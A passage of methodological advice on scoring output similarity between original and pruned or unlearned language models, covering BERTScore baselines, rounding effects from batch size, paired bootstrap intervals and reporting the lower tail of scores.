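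None of these studies scored the diverging answers with BERTScore or sentence embeddings. The closest figures are from the unlearning study, where the unmodified Llama 3 scored 0.98 and 0.99 against itself, but they are only relevant if the scores are below 1 because the model was run twice. Same-model similarity is probably higher under greedy decoding than under sampling, since many greedy answers match completely and the others match up to the first near-tie between tokens.

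Siam and colleagues may have run everything on one machine with the same batch size, in which case a rerun of the original model would probably give identical answers. But deleting neurons changes the sizes of the model's matrices, which can change the order in which numbers are added and therefore how they are rounded. Removing neurons that do nothing useful could therefore still alter some answers. An identical rerun wouldn't show this effect, but running the original at a different batch size would give a rough idea of how much rounding alone can change the answers.

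### What to report

A report should give each task its own score, along with the floor and the ceiling. Pairing the original's answer to each prompt with the modified model's answer to a different prompt is an easy way to get the floor. This is better than using BERTScore's baseline, which comes from random web sentences, because a chat model's answers may share stock phrases even when their content is unrelated. For sampled outputs, the ceiling comes from comparing pairs of the original's own answers to the same prompt. For greedy outputs, it comes from rerunning the original, ideally also with a different batch size.

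Readers also need to know the encoder and, for BERTScore, the layer. The BERTScore package on PyPI prints a code with every result, such as "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0", which gives the model, layer, weighting and software version, so copying it into a paper would be enough. The choice of encoder can matter even when the averages look stable. Dalla Pria and colleagues scored their answers with four encoders. The encoders agreed closely on which questions GPT-5 answered most consistently (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely for Gemini (0.71).

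Every comparison between pruning schemes needs a paired confidence interval, because the pruned models all answer the same prompts. The interval is based on the reverse-pruned model's score minus the selectively pruned model's score for each prompt. It comes from drawing 200 of these differences at random with replacement, averaging them, and repeating this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval is about ±0.018 with pairing and ±0.039 without, so a gap of 0.03 would be clear only with pairing.

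If the models answer each prompt several times, the resampling should still be over prompts. Thirty answers to one question make 435 pairs, but those pairs provide no information about other questions. With random pruning, the choice of neurons adds variation that an interval over prompts does not include. Siam and colleagues repeated random pruning with two random seeds, which is better than one but too few to estimate that variation well.

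The mean should also be reported with the lower tail of the scores. If 180 of 200 replies score 0.98 and 20 are gibberish that scores 0.10, the mean is about 0.89, the same as if every reply had changed slightly and scored 0.89. At 35% selective pruning, the 7B Coder model fell into repetition on 13% of outputs in its own specialty, so a similar mixture is quite possible in conversation. The spread can also differ when the mean doesn't. In Hao's results without chat history, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4o mini had almost the same average similarity, but nano's scores were clearly less spread out.

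One simple way to measure the tail is to find the score that 5% of the original model's comparisons with itself fall below, then count how many of the modified model's replies score below it. With 200 prompts and no real change, about 10 should. If 40 do, someone should read those 40 replies.
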